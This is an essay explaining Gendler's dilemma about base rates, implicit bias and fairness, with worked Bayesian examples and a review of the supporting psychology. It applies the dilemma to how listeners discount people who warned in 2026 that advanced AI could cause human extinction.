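# Gendler's dilemma about group statistics, applied to people who warn about AI risk

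## Base rates, credibility and warnings about AI

Gendler's dilemma is a problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief, and is named after the Yale philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler. In *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, Gendler (2011) argued that people who live in a society structured by race, and who reject its racial categories, face a disadvantage either way: they fail to take in accurate information about groups, or they take it in and have to work to suppress the associations that come with it. Her cases are mainly about race, but people also sort one another by employer, politics and opinion, including when they decide whom to believe. In September 2026 this happened very publicly to people who warn that advanced AI could end in catastrophe.

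On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. The post passed 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) reported for Axios that David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the uproar was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. Sacks has also blamed AI alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". On September 14 Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy".

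The people most alarmed by AI are usually called "doomers." If the word means someone who thinks we will die unless we change what we are doing, Coxon said in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, "I'm definitely a doomer." Someone who hears his warning and then the label has to decide how much weight to give the label. Probability theory has a worked answer for simpler cases of the same kind.

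### The pilot and the jets

Gendler opens her paper with a puzzle from *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a CIA handbook by Richards Heuer. During the Vietnam War, a fighter strafes an American reconnaissance plane at twilight, and the American pilot identifies the fighter as Cambodian. Of the fighters in the area, 85 percent are Vietnamese and 15 percent are Cambodian. In tests with equal numbers of each, the pilot identified the right country 80 percent of the time. How likely is it that the fighter was Cambodian?

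Most people answer well over 50 percent, and many say 80. The correct answer is 41 percent, which is easiest to see by imagining that the pilot meets 100 jets.

| | He calls it Vietnamese | He calls it Cambodian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese jets | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Cambodian jets | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

The pilot says "Cambodian" 29 times and is right 12 times, or about 41 percent of the time. His mistakes about Vietnamese jets outnumber his correct calls about Cambodian ones because Vietnamese jets are much more common, not because anything is wrong with him.

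The 15 percent in this story is a *base rate*: the share of a group that has some trait, known before anyone learns anything about the individual. A person with only that figure to go on should think it 15 percent likely that the fighter was Cambodian. That is the *prior*, the probability before a piece of evidence comes in. The 41 percent is the *posterior*, the probability afterwards. Bayes' theorem gives the step from one to the other:

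P(Cambodian, given that he says so) = (0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

People who answer 80 percent commit *base-rate neglect*, which means estimating a probability without using a relevant base rate. Their answer would be correct if there were as many Cambodian jets as Vietnamese ones, as there were in the test but not in the war.

However, base rates matter less when there is better *individuating evidence*, meaning evidence about the particular jet or person rather than the group. The pilot's report is evidence of this kind. If he were right 95 percent of the time, the probability that the jet was Cambodian would be 77 percent instead of 41. If his accuracy were unchanged but a second, equally accurate pilot who made his mistakes independently also called the jet Cambodian, the probability would be 74 percent.

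All these percentages can serve as *credences*, degrees of belief between 0 and 1. An *outright belief* is cruder. Someone who believes outright that the jet was Vietnamese simply treats that as true. Someone with a credence of 0.41 that it was Cambodian should not believe outright that it was, but would be foolish to ignore the possibility when planning the next flight.

The pilot's report is also *testimony*, a statement that a speaker presents as true and that others may accept on the speaker's word. A speaker's *credibility* is how likely a hearer thinks a statement is to be true because that speaker made it. The pilot's credibility comes from his performance on the test. If he had done no better than a coin toss, his report would leave his commander's estimate at 15 percent, where it started.

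Suppose that nobody has tested this pilot, but his commander knows that pilots from his squadron are right only 60 percent of the time. If she applies the squadron's figure to him, her final estimate is 21 percent instead of 41. This is *class-based discounting*, which means lowering a speaker's credibility because of a group the speaker belongs to. The squadron is her *reference class*, the group whose base rate she uses to judge an individual. She could have chosen a different one, since the pilot also belongs to the graduates of some flying school and to the men under thirty, and those groups may have quite different records.

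### Who warns about AI in 2026

An *AI risk warner* is someone who publicly says that advanced AI may cause catastrophic harm, including human extinction. The term covers people who have little else in common.

Some of the people who warn about AI risk are academics. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the neural network research behind current systems, and both have warned of extinction. Hinton puts the chance of doom at 10 to 20 percent, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), though he adds that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts it at 99.99 percent. Not all eminent researchers give such warnings. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the danger is much smaller than that of nuclear war.

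Others who warn about AI risk run the companies that build it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Elon Musk has said about 20 percent. In mid-September Amodei called it "reckless" to build AI too fast. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to slow the pace, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm*.

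Their employees have spoken up in larger numbers. On July 28, 2026, staff at companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on launch day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller laboratories. A day later, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) put the count above 1,200, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 soon afterwards. The signatories include Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

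The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build tools that can "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Nolan describes the tools as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. This request is much milder than Coxon's post. People can want such tools without expecting extinction, so the letter shouldn't be read as 1,134 predictions of it. Some current staff go further. Mason (2026), in *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, answered Coxon by putting the danger at ">10% within the next decade".

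Others who warn about AI have quit jobs at AI companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, a little before Coxon, and wrote that "we may not survive this". Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was designing faster chips for AI, because he thought progress was already too fast. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, reproduces his statement. Campaigners also give warnings, including Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but he says that about six members of Congress came through a single meeting in September to ask him how much time was left.

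All the credences here except Yampolskiy's are low. Hinton and Amodei do not believe outright that AI will kill everyone, and their own estimates imply that it probably will not. The estimates also cover somewhat different things, since Amodei's is for any catastrophic outcome and Hubinger's is for only a ten-year period.

### Grounds for discounting a warner

A hearer can disagree with a warning without discounting the person who gives it. The Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026) reports that in the week of Coxon's post, Trump told a reporter "It's going to be fine" and said there would always be something to stop the machines. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future. Both responses are about AI, whether or not they are good ones. Discounting a person who warns about AI means giving their word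 less weight, and a hearer might do so because of what warners predict, what they stand to gain, or their race, gender or age.

A few days later, Trump turned to past predictions, writing that those who say AI will destroy the world "are the same people that said, just a short time ago," that climate change would do it. His post, printed in Hindustan Times' *'Will be bigger than internet'*, names none of them. He repeated the charge the following week, and Truthout's *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears* disputed its premise, citing an estimate of 546,000 heat deaths a year over the past decade. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made a looser version of the charge when he said "we've all seen this movie before", as reported in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

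Trump's version is about individuals, so it would need a list of names and what each person said about the climate. Johnson's is about a type of prediction, whoever makes it. The web essay *Memetic Judo #1* sets out Johnson's kind of argument, that forecasts of extinction have always failed and so this one is dubious, and grants that it has some force, though not much. In the pilot example, this argument corresponds more to the rarity of Cambodian jets than to doubt about the pilot. Johnson also paraphrased Trump as saying that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Hubinger, whose estimate is a little over 10 percent, could also think that more likely than not. The remark counts against an outright belief that everyone will die, but most of the warners who give numbers have only a credence that this will happen.

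People of differing politics discount claims about AI because of the speaker's supposed interests. In November 2025, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said of the company heads that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but then said people should believe them about the danger. These positions are more consistent than they sound, because a manufacturer who calls his own product dangerous is usually speaking against his interest. Trump took such warnings as a sign of a hoax, asking in a post quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt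 them. Some AI boosters argue that these leaders do have a motive, because strict rules would favor the biggest companies.

Evidence about a particular person can weaken this sort of discount. Coxon told Axios, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, that he left Anthropic with no equity and nothing to gain from a higher valuation, because he had been there four months and staff must stay six before their shares vest. thezvi responds to the wider charge of marketing by pointing out that the companies discourage their own employees from talking about extinction, which would make little sense if they were using the warnings for publicity. Neither point rules out other motives, such as loyalty to a movement.

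Coxon's loyalties troubled Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says that he took the story "more or less at face value" until he learned of Coxon's ties to effective altruism, a movement for doing as much good as possible, some of whose donors fund work on AI risk. After that, he saw Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" with a network behind him (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the board). Goertzel still grants that Coxon is technically able and that his fear "seems heartfelt", but he gives the resignation less weight as news. If someone feared AI before joining a laboratory, his resignation is weaker evidence of what he saw there. The inference is fair, but Coxon's biography only partly supports it. He read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and it shaped his views,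 yet a former colleague remembers a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. The inference also does not apply to Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic when he agreed.

The label "doomer" also covers more than one kind of warning. In 2025 Sacks was already attacking a "doomer cult" over fears of mass unemployment, as Struyk reported in *Trump AI czar hits back at 'doomer cult' and mass-unemployment fears*. Someone who discounts "doomers" in general may be pooling forecasts about jobs with forecasts about extinction, and the pooled group's record of error would be weak evidence about either.

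Race, gender and age are the grounds for doubting a speaker that are closest to Gendler's own cases. Reporters gave Coxon's age, and a listener could easily think 27 too young to be taken seriously, but none of the dismissals quoted above relies on age. Many people who would be ashamed to doubt a speaker because of her race feel no shame in doubting a doomer. This difference matters because Gendler holds that her problem arises for "any prevalent yet disavowed categorization schema", and it is not obvious that anyone who uses the category "doomer" disavows it.

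Suppose a hearer learns that a speaker is a doomer and believes her less. If people who warn about AI risk have a known error rate, a hearer who ignores it seems to repeat the mistake of those who answered 80 percent. If they also have a claim to equal treatment, a hearer who uses that rate seems to wrong them. Gendler's choice requires an accurate figure and an egalitarian commitment that counts against using it, and either might be missing here. Does a hearer who discounts a warning because of the speaker's group face Gendler's choice, a different one, or none?

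## Gendler's argument

In the summer of 1995 the White House told the historian John Hope Franklin, author of *From Slavery to Freedom*, that he would receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom. On the night before the ceremony he gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club, a Washington social club where he was a member. As he walked through the club with his guests, a woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. He patiently told her that all the attendants wore uniforms and that perhaps one of them could help her.

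Gendler tells this story right after the puzzle about the pilot and the jets. Franklin was black, as were nearly all of the club's many attendants. He had been its first black member and was still one of very few. The woman made a mistake, but apparently not the same one as the people who answer 80 percent. She saw a black man in the lobby and concluded that he was an attendant, which was statistically more likely than his being a member.

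Gendler then applies her argument to her readers. She doesn't mention Franklin's race for most of the story, and even cuts the word "white" from his description of the woman. She suspects that readers worked out his race anyway, from the title of his book or from the coat check. If so, they relied on associations much as the woman did, but this bothers them less because they happened to be right.

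Gendler concedes in a footnote that most books on American slavery are by authors who are not black. She checked one online guide to the best of them, and none of the seven authors it listed was of African descent. A reader who guessed Franklin's race from the title of his book was therefore relying on what seemed typical, a shortcut that psychologists call the representativeness heuristic, and not on an accurate base rate.

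The woman's inference is also weak because it ignores Franklin's suit. If the club had 40 black attendants, all in uniform, and two black members, 95 percent of the black men there would be attendants, but none of those in suits would be. Gendler says only that the odds were "perhaps" high enough to make the woman's assumption rational.

### The steps

Gendler doesn't number the steps of her argument. Laid out one at a time, they run roughly like this:

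1. In a society with a history of racial injustice, some traits are more common in one racial group than in another.
2. A rational person encodes this information, which means that she stores it in memory, where it can affect her later judgments.
3. Encoding it gives her automatic associations between the group and the trait.
4. If she is committed to racial equality, she rejects those associations.
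5. Having associations that she rejects costs her something as a thinker, because they distort what she notices or because she spends effort holding them back.
6. If she avoids that cost by not encoding the information, she commits base-rate neglect.
7. So she pays an epistemic cost, a loss in what she knows or in how well she reasons, whatever she does.

Gendler's main example of a group difference is crime. In the mid-1990s, police in 23 of the 80 largest American cities arrested black people for homicide at more than ten times the rate for white people. She adds that arrest figures exaggerate the real difference, that the country's legacy of racial injustice explains it, and that black Americans also make up a disproportionate share of the victims.

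The claim about automatic associations draws on Gendler's earlier work. She uses the word *alief* for a habitual response that can conflict with what a person believes. Someone who steps onto a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believes it will hold and trembles anyway. She thinks racial associations work the same way. In 1995 the psychologists Devine and Elliott asked people at the University of Wisconsin to list the traits in the stereotype of black Americans. Participants who rejected the stereotype knew it just as well as those who accepted it, and Gendler holds that knowing it is enough to trigger the associations.

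However, knowing a stereotype is different from knowing a statistic. "Lazy" and "musical" were on the Wisconsin list, and neither is a measured difference between groups. Gendler says that a person who learned the facts about race and crime would also associate the two more strongly on a test. She presents this as a consequence of how minds work and doesn't report an experiment that checks it. Alex Madva, in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*, discusses a case that comes closer to such evidence. Observers are often less likely to take a woman at the head of a table for the group's leader than a man in the same seat. The psychologist Virginia Valian suggested that these observers may just be responding to the fact that most leaders are men. If she is right, a true generalization can reduce a particular woman's authority even when nobody means to undermine her.

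### Two conclusions on one page

The last page of Gendler's article contains two different conclusions, and people who discuss her dilemma often run them together.

In her closing section, Gendler presents a choice between "explicit irrationality through base-rate neglect" and "implicit irrationality through encoding associations that you reflectively reject." Both options are failures of reason, so this can be called the *irrational-either-way* version of the dilemma. It doesn't require that anyone be treated unfairly. Equality matters here only because the thinker believes in it and her associations conflict with that belief. A contented racist with the same associations would have no reason to suppress them and so would escape the problem. Gendler had noticed this in 2008, when she listed changing one's ideals to fit as one of three possible responses to living in a society that violates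 them.

A few lines earlier, Gendler concludes that people in such a society apparently can't be "both rational and equitable." In this *rational-or-fair* version, accuracy conflicts with fairness. The contented racist doesn't escape the dilemma, because he is unfair whether or not he minds. Gendler gives this version little separate support. She argues that as long as crime rates differ between groups, a perfectly rational decision maker will treat their members differently, and she assumes that this is inequitable.

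Most later writers discuss the rational-or-fair version. Andy Egan, whose comments follow Gendler's article in the same journal, describes three ways to respond in a passage that Madva quotes. People can use racial categories without thinking and end up with "bad stereotype-concordant inferences," use the categories and work to suppress those inferences, or avoid the categories and miss the base rates. Egan's "bad" could mean inaccurate or unjust, so the passage fits either version.

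Madva takes it to mean unjust. He compares unreflective stereotyping to "waving the white flag in the fight against prejudice," and he sets epistemic goods, such as knowing demographic facts, against ethical goods, such as treating people fairly. In a shorter piece, *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue*, he calls the result a "tragic normative dilemma." He attributes it to Gendler and Egan and denies that it is tragic.

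Puddifoot (2017), in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, states the rational-or-fair version most exactly. To be ethical, it seems we must treat people from different groups "as equally likely to possess certain traits," but to gain knowledge, it seems our responses must reflect real inequalities. She imagines Farah and Timothy, who grew up in societies with few women in senior scientific posts and who both picture a man whenever someone mentions a senior scientist. Each is choosing candidates for a junior research job in the hope of finding a future leader. Farah removes any sign of gender from the applications and Timothy doesn't. If there is a dilemma, Farah is fairer but Timothy is better placed to judge correctly. Puddifoot doubts that Timothy is better placed. Puddifoot (2019) lists Gendler and Egan among the philosophers who have argued for a dilemma of this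 kind.

The philosopher Rima Basu extends the problem from automatic associations to beliefs. In *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, she asks "what if the evidence we have supports something we morally shouldn't believe?" In her example, which is close to Franklin's case, someone assumes from a person's skin color alone that the person is a member of staff. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, she cites Gendler for the idea that a racist world will supply evidence for racist beliefs. Basu's question would apply even to someone who studied the figures calmly and believed what they supported, without ever having an automatic stereotype come to mind. She thinks the conflict between evidence and morality may be only apparent, because moral considerations may affect which beliefs are justified.

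If experiments showed that people are not harmed by having associations they reject, that would seriously weaken the irrational-either-way version but would not affect Basu's question.

### Faces, exams and colored words

Gendler reports three findings to show that such associations are harmful. The best supported is about recognizing faces. In a typical experiment, participants look at a series of faces, perhaps 12 black and 12 white, and a little later say which faces they recognize in a second series that mixes old faces with new ones. With faces of other races, they more often fail to recognize faces they saw and more often claim to recognize faces they didn't. Meissner and Brigham reviewed nearly 40 such studies in 2001, with more than 5,000 participants in total, and found this pattern consistently. Lee and Penrod found it again in a 2022 meta-analysis.

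Part of the explanation is practice, since most people see more faces of their own race. Gendler is interested in a further hypothesis, that a white viewer who glimpses a black face uses some of her limited attention to register its race and has less left for features such as the eyebrows. She compares this to having to remember an area code as well as the seven digits of a local phone number. In support, she cites experiments in which white participants found one black face among many white ones faster than one white face among many black ones. Similarly, people find a Q among O's faster than an O among Q's, because the Q has an extra feature to detect.

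The face effect, even if real, is not good evidence for Gendler's argument. People also remember faces of their own race less well when experimenters say that the faces belong to students at another university or fans of another team. Joshua Mugg, a philosopher who replied to Gendler in 2013, concludes that the poorer memory comes from dividing people into in-groups and out-groups, not from racism. The effect doesn't seem to depend on knowing base rates either. Infants develop a version of it before they could know any crime figures, so a person who refused to learn such figures would presumably still confuse faces.

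Gendler's next finding is *stereotype threat*, in which people do worse at a task when something reminds them that others expect their group to do badly at it. In 1995 Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson gave black and white college students half an hour of hard verbal questions from the Graduate Record Exam, which American universities use in graduate admissions. They told some students that the test would diagnose their intellectual ability and told others that it was only a laboratory exercise. After the researchers adjusted for the students' SAT scores, black students did worse than white students on the "diagnostic" test but about as well on the exercise. Because of that adjustment, the result applies to black and white students with similar SAT scores and doesn't show that changing the description closed the whole gap between the groups.

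Gendler treats stereotype threat as an epistemic matter because a student who experiences it seems to lose knowledge. She may blank on a fact she would easily recall at home, or check three times that 11 × 11 is 121.

When Gendler wrote, she could point to hundreds of studies of stereotype threat in dozens of domains. Larger and stricter studies have since given it less support. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts tested more than 2,000 Dutch high school students in a study published in 2018, with a design that reviewers had approved in advance. Reminding girls of the stereotype about girls and mathematics made no overall difference to their scores. In 2014 two teams repeated a well-known experiment in which Asian American women did better at mathematics after thinking about being Asian and worse after thinking about being women. Gibson and colleagues found the pattern among women who knew of the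 stereotypes, but Moon and Roeder did not find it. None of these teams repeated Steele and Aronson's experiment on race and verbal ability, so they haven't refuted it. But a philosopher writing now could not treat the effect as a settled fact, as Gendler reasonably did in 2011.

Even a large and reliable stereotype threat effect would be of limited use to Gendler. As Mugg points out, stereotype threat harms the people whom a stereotype is about, which doesn't show that those who apply the stereotype to others suffer any cognitive loss. A stereotype can make a nervous job applicant underperform without affecting the reasoning of the hiring manager, who may know that this is happening.

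The remaining finding does concern the person doing the judging. The psychologist Jennifer Richeson and her colleagues, including Nicole Shelton, recruited white college students who had already taken an Implicit Association Test. This test compares how fast people sort faces and words when white faces share a category with positive words and when black faces do. Each student talked with either a black or a white student who posed as the manager of the laboratory. The white students then did the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as "red" in blue ink and have to name the color of the ink. The conversations were all polite, but those who had talked to the black student did worse on the task, on average, than those who had talked to the white student. The difference was larger for students who more easily linked black faces with negative words. Gendler thinks they did worse because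 they had used up mental effort controlling their associations.

Psychologists use the term *ego depletion* for the general idea that exerting self-control leaves a person with less of it for the next task. In 2016, however, Hagger and colleagues reported a test in 23 laboratories with more than 2,100 participants, and the average effect was close to zero. In 2021 Vohs and colleagues reported another test, in 36 laboratories with more than 3,500 participants, and found at most a tiny effect.

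Neither project included conversations between people of different races, so Richeson's result may hold up even if the general idea doesn't. Richeson describes interracial contact as a stressor, and a student who was nervous about giving offense could do badly on the Stroop task without having used up any reserve of self-control. But this explanation doesn't help Gendler much, because her argument requires the poor performance to come from the effort of holding back associations, and someone could be nervous without having encoded any statistics.

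Mugg himself replies to the Stroop finding by suggesting that constant use of mental control may be good for people. He cites the psychologist Ellen Bialystok, known for arguing that bilinguals benefit from having to keep two languages apart. That support is shaky, because Dick and colleagues found no such advantage in a 2019 study of more than 4,500 American children. But Mugg doesn't really need it, because Gendler has to show that using mental control has a drawback, and the depletion research no longer shows one.

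If stereotype threat and depletion both turned out to be too small to matter, groups would still differ, people would still have associations that they reject, and ignoring a relevant base rate would still make estimates worse, as a matter of arithmetic. The argument would mainly lose the claim that having those associations impairs thinking. A person could learn the statistic, disown the association and think roughly as well as before, so little would remain of the irrational-either-way version. The rational-or-fair version would survive because it does not depend on depletion, but it needs an argument that reason requires people to use the statistic and that fairness forbids it.

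### Insurance in six towns

A person might also try to avoid the associations by leaving out the group information. Gendler thinks people do this, and she cites as evidence a 2000 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues. Participants read about Dave Johnson, an insurance executive deciding whether to sell home insurance in six towns. Each year, fire or break-ins damage 10 percent of the houses in three of the towns and less than 1 percent in the other three. Some participants also read that the high-risk towns were 85 percent black and the low-risk towns 85 percent white.

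Participants who read nothing about race tended to say that Johnson should charge more in the riskier towns. Those who read about race tended to insist on the same premium everywhere, especially if they were liberal. Tetlock calls such figures *forbidden base rates*, meaning statistics that a good Bayesian would use without hesitation but that deeply offend a political or religious community. Gendler says the participants engaged in "a kind of epistemic self-censorship on non-epistemic grounds."

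Madva doubts that anyone in the study made an epistemic mistake. The researchers told participants only that they were studying how people make judgments, and never asked them to maximize Johnson's profits. Participants who read nothing about race probably assumed that maximizing profits was the task. Those who did read about it may have thought they were supposed to avoid making an injustice worse, in which case an equal premium was a sensible answer. Tetlock's own report supports Madva. Liberals were no more inclined than others to challenge the statistics or to claim that equal prices would be most profitable in the long run. They said that it was wrong to burden people who were already disadvantaged. Madva says the real test would be to tell participants to make money and see whether they still overlooked the risk once race came up.

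An even simpler approach would be to ask them how many houses in a hundred will be damaged next year. Someone can answer "about ten" for the riskier towns and still decide that everyone should pay the same premium. Base-rate neglect is a fault in the estimate, not in that decision. Gendler partly concedes this distinction when she says that a person worried about racial inequality could take the figures into account and then discount them when setting the price.

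The study is also an odd example of ignoring a *racial* statistic, because once Johnson knows that 10 percent of the houses in a town suffer damage each year, the town's racial makeup adds nothing to his estimate. Participants were rejecting a figure about houses because it correlated with race. This supports the psychological claim that egalitarians avoid statistics tainted by an association with race, but it doesn't show whether someone who refuses to judge a stranger by his race is less rational for doing so.

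### Keeping associations quiet

Two further replies accept most of Gendler's psychology but deny that people can't escape the dilemma. Madva's reply depends on *accessibility*, or how easily a piece of information comes to mind. He argues that knowledge of stereotypes does harm when it is too accessible, and that people can make it less accessible without losing it.

Madva first has to show that this would not be an epistemic loss. He says that nobody is trying to know everything, and that not knowing whether the number of oxygen atoms in the room is even or odd is no failing. Information is worth having for some purpose. Knowing stereotypes does serve a purpose, since anyone who forgot them entirely could no longer recognize that an employer had turned down an applicant because of one. So Madva agrees with Gendler that ignorance of them would be harmful. He wants a stereotype to come to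 mind when someone needs to identify an injustice, but not when she is reading a job application.

Madva's best example comes from experiments where participants press one button when they see a person with a gun and another when they see a person with a cell phone. Many are quicker to "shoot" unarmed black people than unarmed white people. In 2010 Mendoza and colleagues had participants rehearse the plan "If I see a gun, then I will shoot!", and their racial bias fell significantly. The plan made participants fairer by directing their attention to better evidence, the object in the person's hand, which is the only thing that matters for the task. Madva also reports that participants showed less implicit bias when they had planned to think the word "safe" on seeing a black face, and he mentions Louise Antony's suggestion that men who interrupt women adopt the plan "If she's talking, then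 I won't!"

These results come from short laboratory sessions, and it is unclear how long the effects last. In 2016 Lai and colleagues reported testing nine ways to reduce implicit racial preferences, including if-then plans, on more than 6,000 students. All nine worked immediately, but none had a detectable effect a few hours or days later. Madva compares such exercises to learning vocabulary from flashcards, which also takes more than one session, and he places more weight on lasting commitments to fairness. Still, the study is a reason to be less optimistic than he is about what individuals can do.

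In *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017), Charles Lassiter and Nathan Ballantyne argue that people absorb discriminatory information from their society, but that much of it stays inactive until something triggers it. People can therefore arrange their immediate surroundings to avoid these triggers, which Lassiter and Ballantyne prefer to trying to change the people themselves. Farah's anonymous applications work this way. She still knows that most senior scientists are men and doesn't try to suppress the thought, but nothing on the page prompts it.

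One objection is that Farah still commits base-rate neglect, because a statistic that never comes to mind might as well be missing. Lassiter and Ballantyne reply that failing to think of something doesn't always amount to neglecting it. That seems right when the information is irrelevant, as a person's race is to whether he is holding a phone. But if gender did help to predict which applicant would become a leading scientist, Farah would have arranged not to use relevant evidence. Nor can everyone do as she does, since a waiter can't avoid seeing his customers' race, and the woman at the Cosmos Club couldn't avoid seeing Franklin's.

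Madva faces the same difficulty over relevant statistics, and he answers that we should access a stereotype when it is relevant to the task. This is a good answer to someone who complains only that unwanted associations keep getting in the way, but to someone who thinks it unfair to use the statistic at all, it sounds like a decision to be accurate and accept the unfairness. Madva doubts that clear cases of this conflict exist in the fight against prejudice, though he doesn't claim to prove that they are impossible. He thinks that when moral and epistemic aims seem to conflict, people may have good reason to revise the aims.

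### Prevalent yet disavowed

Gendler intends her argument to apply beyond race, to any categories that are "prevalent yet disavowed," and the two adjectives can serve as a test. A category creates Gendler's dilemma for someone only if it is so common in their society that they make the associations automatically, and only if they reject those associations on reflection.

Some categories fail one half of the test. Madva imagines arriving in Montreal and hearing from several locals that the elderly there are exceptionally good drivers. He might think better of older taxi drivers for fifteen minutes, but a lifetime of jokes about elderly drivers would then outweigh what the locals said. The local belief isn't prevalent enough in his own experience to stick. "Drunk driver" fails the other half. Nearly everyone associates drunk drivers with poor judgment and thinks the association is fair, so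 it causes no inner conflict.

The test fits the irrational-either-way version closely, because disavowal is a fact about the person who does the sorting. It fits the rational-or-fair version less well, because that version depends on whether the people in the category have a claim to equal treatment, and they can have one that the person sorting them doesn't recognize. A man who is happy to think that women can't do physics disavows nothing, but he still treats the women he passes over unfairly.

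A listener who hears the word "doomer" has the conflict Gendler described only if the label automatically brings associations to mind and she thinks they shouldn't count. If she is comfortable with them, she doesn't have this conflict, but the person she has stopped listening to may still have a complaint.

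## Whether accuracy requires judging people by group statistics

The rational-or-fair version of Gendler's dilemma assumes that people judge less accurately when they set aside an accurate group statistic. Puddifoot argues that this is often false. She is writing about automatic stereotyping, in which someone's group brings a trait to mind whether or not the person judging wants it to. She counts any association of a trait with one group more than with others as a stereotype, so a stereotype can match the real figures. She thinks that applying even an accurate stereotype tends to distort how people use the other evidence, which is usually more informative.

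### How a stereotype spoils other evidence

In 1981 the psychologist Claudia Cohen showed people a film of a woman talking with a man. The woman wore glasses and drank beer. Participants who believed she was a librarian were more likely to remember the glasses, and those who believed she was a waitress were more likely to remember the beer.

Participants who learned her job before the film did remember 7 percent more about her, on average, than those who learned it afterwards. Puddifoot replies that a smaller but balanced set of memories is often better. She imagines a panel hiring a researcher for a neuroscience lab. Its members recall that one candidate took a career break to have a child, but forget that she spent a semester as a visiting fellow at a prestigious foreign institution. They would judge her commitment better if they remembered only her qualifications.

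A stereotype can also create false memories. In 2007 Justin Levinson gave participants the same description of an ambiguous confrontation in a bar, but called the main character William, Tyronne or Kawika. Participants recalled more aggressive acts by Tyronne, whether or not the description contained them. However, in her later chapter *Stereotypes, Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Dispositions*, Puddifoot allows that people sometimes remember best what contradicts a stereotype. So the memory research is a reason to expect distortion, but not in any particular direction.

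Stereotypes also affect how people interpret behavior. In a 1976 study by Birt Duncan, participants watched one person shove another. 75 percent called the shove violent when the person shoving was black and the victim was white, compared with 17 percent when the races were reversed. Participants also tended to explain a black person's shove by his character and a white person's by the situation. Puddifoot applies this to a woman who stumbles over her words while explaining a concept at a scientific conference. She may lack knowledge or just be nervous, but a listener who associates science with men is likely to suspect that she lacks knowledge, and that a man who stumbled in the same way was nervous.

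A defender of group statistics could answer that base rates should matter most when an event is ambiguous. If two explanations fit the stumble equally well, the one that was more probable beforehand is still more probable. Puddifoot's best reply comes from her work on medicine, where a patient's group is often useful evidence.

Puddifoot's *Stereotyping Patients* reports that 41 percent of black Americans have hypertension, compared with 27 percent of white Americans. A doctor has time to consider only a few possible diagnoses, so it helps to begin with likely ones. Similarly, the symptoms of lead poisoning, which include headaches, high blood pressure and poor concentration, fit many other conditions. A doctor who knows that her patient comes from a poor district with bad housing may be more likely to think of lead than one who knows only the symptoms.

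The same associations can mislead her. Gordon Moskowitz and colleagues flashed faces at doctors too quickly for them to notice. The doctors were quicker to recognize the names of diseases that doctors associate with African Americans after an African American face. Some of those diseases, such as hypertension and sickle cell disease, are more common among African Americans, but others, including drug abuse, are not. An accurate association can also bring up inaccurate ones. A doctor who thinks of sickle cell disease because her patient is black may also think of him as uncooperative, and then give less weight to what he tells her.

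A doctor with accurate figures can still make the mistake of counting them twice, which Puddifoot calls "double book-keeping." Suppose a black patient has a headache, and headaches are equally common in people with and without hypertension. The headache is then no evidence about hypertension, so the doctor's credence that he has it should stay at 41 percent. But if, because he is black, she treats the headache as twice as likely in someone with hypertension as in someone without it, her credence rises to 58 percent. His race has affected her estimate once as a base rate and again through her reading of the headache.

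This is a good answer to the defender. The listener at the conference can let a base rate affect her conclusion, but she can't also treat the stumble as new evidence of ignorance when it fits nerves equally well. But this is an argument against misusing the base rate, and a doctor who counted it only once would still benefit. Puddifoot agrees that doctors need such figures, and says that a doctor who risked a wrong diagnosis to treat everyone alike could rightly be accused of negligence.

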